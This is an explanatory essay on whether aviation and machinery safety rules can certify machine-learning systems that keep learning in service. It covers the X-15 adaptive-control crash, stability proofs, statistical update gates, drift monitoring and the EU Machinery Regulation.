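The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space. Its control surfaces were powerful at low altitude and almost useless at the top of its climb. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted its own gains, or how strongly it responded to a given error. The system raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it.

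This worked well enough for the aircraft to survive 64 flights. On the 65th, on 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls, the aircraft drifted off its heading, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. It then began to pitch rapidly up and down, and the adaptive system failed to lower the gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke apart under forces of about 15 g, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

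The adaptive system did not start the spin, but its behaviour afterwards removed what may have been the last chance of recovery. The 64 earlier flights were weak evidence about such an event because none of them had included a hypersonic spin. Even for flights in general, by the zero-failure formula, 64 flights without a loss are only enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the aircraft would be lost on no more than about one flight in 21.

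Nobody had proved that the MH-96's rule for changing gains was stable. In 2010, Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky reproduced the loss of control in a simulation, then reran the simulation with a newer adaptive controller designed from a stability proof. This time the aircraft stayed under control. The result is encouraging, but the newer controller's designers knew which emergency it would face.

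In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with small neural networks that learned in flight. The networks added corrections to the commands for pitch, roll and yaw, and changed their weights when the aircraft did not respond as a reference model predicted. The aircraft's ordinary flight computers limited how large the corrections could be and how quickly they could change. If a network's corrections stayed at these limits for too long, the computers switched back to the conventional controls.

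The team simulated damage by locking one of the horizontal tail surfaces, then had pilots try to fly in formation. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that the adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But pilots also tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. The limits kept the experiment safe. The results show that adaptation can help with one part of a task and harm another.

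### Limiting what may change

The simplest approach is to let only a few parameters change, within fixed limits. Suppose the runway camera's network gives each image a score, and the warning sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers could freeze the network but let the threshold move between 0.4 and 0.6 in service.

Engineers need to test only the two ends of this range, 0.4 and 0.6. Any obstacle that the system detects at 0.6 will also be detected at every lower threshold. If the system passes 3,000 random tests at 0.6 without missing an obstacle, engineers can claim a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 wherever the threshold moves within the range. Tests at 0.4 similarly establish the highest rate of false alarms.

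The same method can cover some learning inside the network. Suppose its last layer multiplies each of 500 features, all between 0 and 1, by its own weight and adds the results to get the score. If each weight may move by at most 0.0001 from its approved value, the score can change by at most 500 × 0.0001, or 0.05. Engineers can test the frozen network with the threshold raised by 0.05. If the network still detects an obstacle, no permitted change to the last layer can make it miss that obstacle at the normal threshold.

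Useful limits are harder to set for changes in earlier layers, because the effects of those changes can multiply as they pass through the network. A guaranteed limit on the output may then be so loose that no model could pass the test. Tight limits also leave the system little room to improve. This approach suits small corrections, such as adjusting for a camera that slowly loses brightness, but is poorly suited to a system meant to recognise new kinds of obstacle.

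Simple, separately verified code should enforce the limits. It can also restrict how fast values change. A threshold that moves by at most 0.01 a day takes at least ten days to go from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives maintenance staff time to notice a problem.

### Proving that the adaptation is stable

A simplified aircraft shows what a stability proof involves. Let x be the angle between the aircraft's nose and the intended direction, and let a measure how quickly an error grows if nobody corrects it. Damage has changed a, and nobody knows its new value. The controller applies a correction of −kx and raises its gain k whenever there is an error:

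dx/dt = ax − kx

dk/dt = γx²

The constant γ sets the speed of learning. To prove that the error dies out, engineers look for a quantity that cannot grow. Here it is

V = x² + (k − a)² / γ

The rate of change of V is 2x(ax − kx) + 2(k − a)x², which is zero, so V keeps its initial value. The gain can only rise, but V limits how high it can go. The total of x² over time is therefore also limited, and the error must shrink to zero. The proof covers every value of a and every gain the rule can produce from a given start, without testing any particular version.

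A proof that the error eventually disappears does not show that it stays small. Suppose a is 5 per second, γ is 1, and the gain starts at zero with an error of one degree. V is then 1 + 25, or 26. The error grows to √26, or 5.1 degrees, before the gain is high enough to reduce it. The gain settles at about 10.1. With γ at 25, the error peaks at 1.4 degrees, but the gain settles at 12.1.

High gains are dangerous because real controls respond with a delay, which the equations omit. If a correction takes a tenth of a second to act, this aircraft begins to oscillate uncontrollably at a gain of about 12.7. Sensor noise can raise the gain to that level even in calm flight. With γ at 1 and noise of about a tenth of a degree, the rule treats the noise as an error and raises the gain by about 0.01 a second. The gain would rise from 10.1 to 12.7 in a little over four minutes.

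Charles Rohrs and colleagues raised this kind of objection in the early 1980s, when they showed that small disturbances and neglected details could destabilise adaptive controllers with stability proofs. Engineers responded by capping the gain and adding a dead zone, which stops learning when the error is small. These remedies help, but the designer must know enough about the aircraft to choose the cap. The proof above also assumes that a correction pushes the nose in the intended direction. If damage reversed the effect of the controls, learning would make the error grow faster.

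Physics provides reasonable equations for flight control, and test flights can check them. Nobody has comparable equations for how a runway looks to a camera. A proof about a vision network that keeps learning in service could show that its weights stay within limits, but not that it will recognise a truck.

### Testing every update automatically

If no proof is available, an automatic gate can test each proposed update and install only those that pass. The FAA's objection is then weaker, because the gate tests every version. The authority would have to examine the gate instead, including its test data and criteria.

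The chance of accepting a dangerous update grows with the number of updates tested. Suppose a system proposes ten updates a day, or 3,650 a year, and one in 50 of them is too dangerous. If the gate has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of these 73 bad updates, it will accept between three and four of them a year on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 98 per cent.

An error budget fixes the total chance of a false acceptance and divides it among the updates. The table shows how many failure-free tests each update needs to support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, where i is the update's position in order of arrival.

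| Chance of error allowed for update i | Tests for the first update | Tests for update 3,650 | Total chance of accepting a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 3,000 | 3,000 | Approaches 100% |
| 5% / 3,650 | 11,200 | 11,200 | At most 5% in the first year |
| 5% / [i × (i + 1)] | 3,690 | 19,400 | At most 5%, however long it runs |
| 5% / 2ⁱ | 3,690 | 2.5 million | At most 5%, however long it runs |

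Halving the allowance each time suits a developer who retries a test a few times, but it soon becomes impractical for a gate. The third rule reduces the allowance more slowly and still keeps the total within 5 per cent. With equal shares, a year of updates needs about 41 million tests. Combining changes into one weekly update would reduce this to about 360,000, because there would be fewer updates to test and each could have a larger allowance.

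These figures assume fresh, independent tests. If the gate reused images, the learning system could gradually fit them. The strict gate also rejects many good updates. An update that fails only once in 10,000 uses has about a 33 per cent chance of passing all 11,200 tests. Rejection is safe if the old version still works, but not if the system needs the update to cope with a fault.

A weekly gate that runs on the ground is close to ordinary offline retraining, except that no engineer approves the release. For most trained components, this seems better than changing the model in flight. It produces a finished version to test, store and restore, and delays updates by only a few days.

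### Recurrent certification and monitoring

The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification, in which a system is recertified at intervals. In the Halldale article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also calls for periodic reassessment of AI systems.

How often to check depends on how quickly a system can become dangerous. If it becomes dangerous at an average rate of r per hour, then fails at a rate of f per hour until the next check, and the checks are T hours apart, the extra failure rate is approximately

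r × (T / 2) × f

Suppose a harmful change happens once in 10,000 hours and then causes a failure every 100 hours on average. Checks every 100 hours would still allow one extra failure per 20,000 hours on average. That rate is five times the aviation limit for a major failure. To meet the limit, the operator would need a perfect check every 20 hours.

Supporters can point out that authorities already license people who keep learning on the job. Airline pilots gain experience and habits throughout their careers, and examiners retest them in simulators at regular intervals. This comparison supports repeated checks, but it doesn't show that a short test is enough for a machine. A short test can be enough for pilots because examiners know a great deal about how people forget skills, and a pilot who handles one engine failure well will probably handle a similar one. The FAA warns against treating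 AI as a person partly because AI malfunctions differ from human ones.

Continuous monitoring shortens the wait between checks. One established method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score. For a component that should err in 1 per cent of uses and would be unacceptable at 5 per cent, each error adds 1.61 to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.041. The score never falls below zero. When it reaches 9.2, the system reverts to its last approved version.

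While the component works properly, this rule reverts by mistake on average no more than once in 10,000 uses. If the error rate jumps to 5 per cent, the rule reverts after about 220 uses, or 11 errors. The floor at zero is essential because, without it, 10,000 good uses would push the running total so far below zero that the monitor would need about 6,000 more uses to react. A confidence sequence for the average error rate since release would also react slowly, because old successes would keep the average low after a recent decline.

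The method reacts too late to an increase in rare failures. Suppose the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 landings to one in 10,000, and the rule allows one mistaken reversion per million landings. The method would take nearly 100,000 landings, with about ten failures, to react. Engineers would have to monitor more frequent warning signs, such as disagreements between the camera and the radar, and show that these become more common before serious failures do.

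Reverting also requires a safe version to go back to. The approved version of a camera model is usually safe. But if a flight controller has adapted to a jammed tail surface, the approved version may be unable to fly the damaged aircraft.

### Forgetting, feedback and diverging fleets

A neural network that learns something new can lose what it knew before. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. While it learned the second set, it lost most of its ability to answer the first. A runway camera that kept learning through a long summer could similarly lose its ability to detect obstacles in snow.

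An automatic gate can miss this forgetting. If one landing in 200 takes place in snow, a test of 11,200 random landings includes about 56 of them. An updated system that misses one obstacle in 100 in snow, but none elsewhere, has a 57 per cent chance of passing. The gate would need a separate criterion for each important condition, and so many more tests. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data or by restricting changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but neither method is guaranteed to prevent it entirely.

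A learning system can also distort its own training data. Suppose the runway warning system learns to treat a warning as correct if the pilots abandon the landing and as false if they continue. In fog, pilots who cannot see the runway will usually obey the warning. Most false alarms in fog then count as correct, and the system learns to produce more of them. When it gives no warning and the aircraft lands safely, it records a success even if it missed an animal beside the runway.

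Flight controllers have a less obvious form of this problem. While a controller keeps the aircraft steady, it receives little information about how the aircraft responds to large commands. Its estimates of that response can drift during hours of smooth flight, with no visible effect until a sudden manoeuvre depends on them. Small, deliberate movements of the controls can provide the missing information, but passengers and engineers may object to them.

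If each aircraft learns separately, a fleet soon has as many versions of the model as it has aircraft, but authorities expect every aircraft to conform to the one certified design. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with the same frozen model, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates three million hours a year. A year without a failure would support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails at most once per million hours. If the models diverge, each accumulates only 3,000 hours, and a year without a failure would support a limit of only one failure per 1,000 hours. Accident investigators would also need a record of the exact weights in use at the time of the accident.

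The manufacturer can avoid this by collecting the data centrally and sending every aircraft the same update. The fleet's experience then counts towards a single version, but a bad update can affect every aircraft on the same day unless the manufacturer releases it in stages.

### Self-evolving machinery in the European Union

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, is more permissive. It covers products from lawnmowers to factory robots and allows machine-learning safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One example might be a system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near and keeps adjusting how it detects people while in use.

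An independent body has to assess such a system, whereas the makers of many other machines can declare for themselves that their machines meet the rules. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the system's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and it must record data about its safety-related decisions.

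In effect, these requirements allow a system to adapt within limits, with an outside assessment at the start. They are workable for the robot arm if separate code enforces a minimum distance and allows learning to increase that distance but not reduce it. They are much harder to meet if learning changes how the system recognises a person, because any update might create a hazard. The regulation does not prescribe a statistical test for such updates. It also leaves "self-evolving" undefined, so manufacturers may dispute whether the term covers a model that learned only before sale.

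The difference from aviation is partly in the consequences of a failure. A factory robot can usually stop when its safety system detects a problem, and a fence can keep people away while it learns, but neither is possible for an aircraft in flight.

### Frozen models also drift

The best objection to banning learning in service is that a frozen model can become unsafe when its environment changes. Some aircraft use infrared cameras to find the runway in poor visibility. These cameras detect the heat of traditional runway lights, but the LED lights that replace them give off much less infrared. Suppose a frozen model fails to find the runway on one approach in 10,000 with the old lights and on one in 100 with the new. Once a tenth of landings are on runways with LEDs, its overall failure rate is about one in 900, or 11 times the original rate.

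Ordinary checks on the operating domain could miss this change. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that appear to be inside the domain only because the domain's definition omits a relevant parameter, in this case the type of lamp. The concept paper recommends methods for detecting drift in recorded data. The FAA expects designers to consider the conditions a model will meet throughout its life and to handle later changes through the aircraft's normal safety programme.

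This objection is a reason to limit how long an approval based on old conditions lasts, but not to let the model update itself in flight. Airports replace their lights over years, which gives the manufacturer time to collect images, retrain the model and test a new release. A model that updated itself would still have had no training on the new lights when it first encountered them, and it might learn the wrong thing from them.

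Learning in flight is much easier to justify after sudden damage, when a new release would come far too late. Even then, engineers have to weigh the aircraft it saves against those it might endanger. Suppose severe damage occurs once in ten million flight hours and adaptation saves half of the aircraft that would otherwise crash. It would then prevent one loss in 20 million hours. If it ran on every flight, it would have to cause fewer losses than it prevents to reduce losses overall, and no feasible test could show a rate that low.

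The designer could instead keep the adaptation switched off until a separate monitor detects damage. If the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, and the adaptation destroys a healthy aircraft in one of every 1,000 false alarms, the adaptation causes one loss in 100 million hours, a fifth of the number it prevents. Engineers could check the one-in-1,000 figure with about 3,000 simulated false alarms and estimate the benefit from simulated damage. They would still have to show that the simulator reproduces the behaviour of a damaged aircraft, and that the monitor's false alarms are as rare as they assumed.
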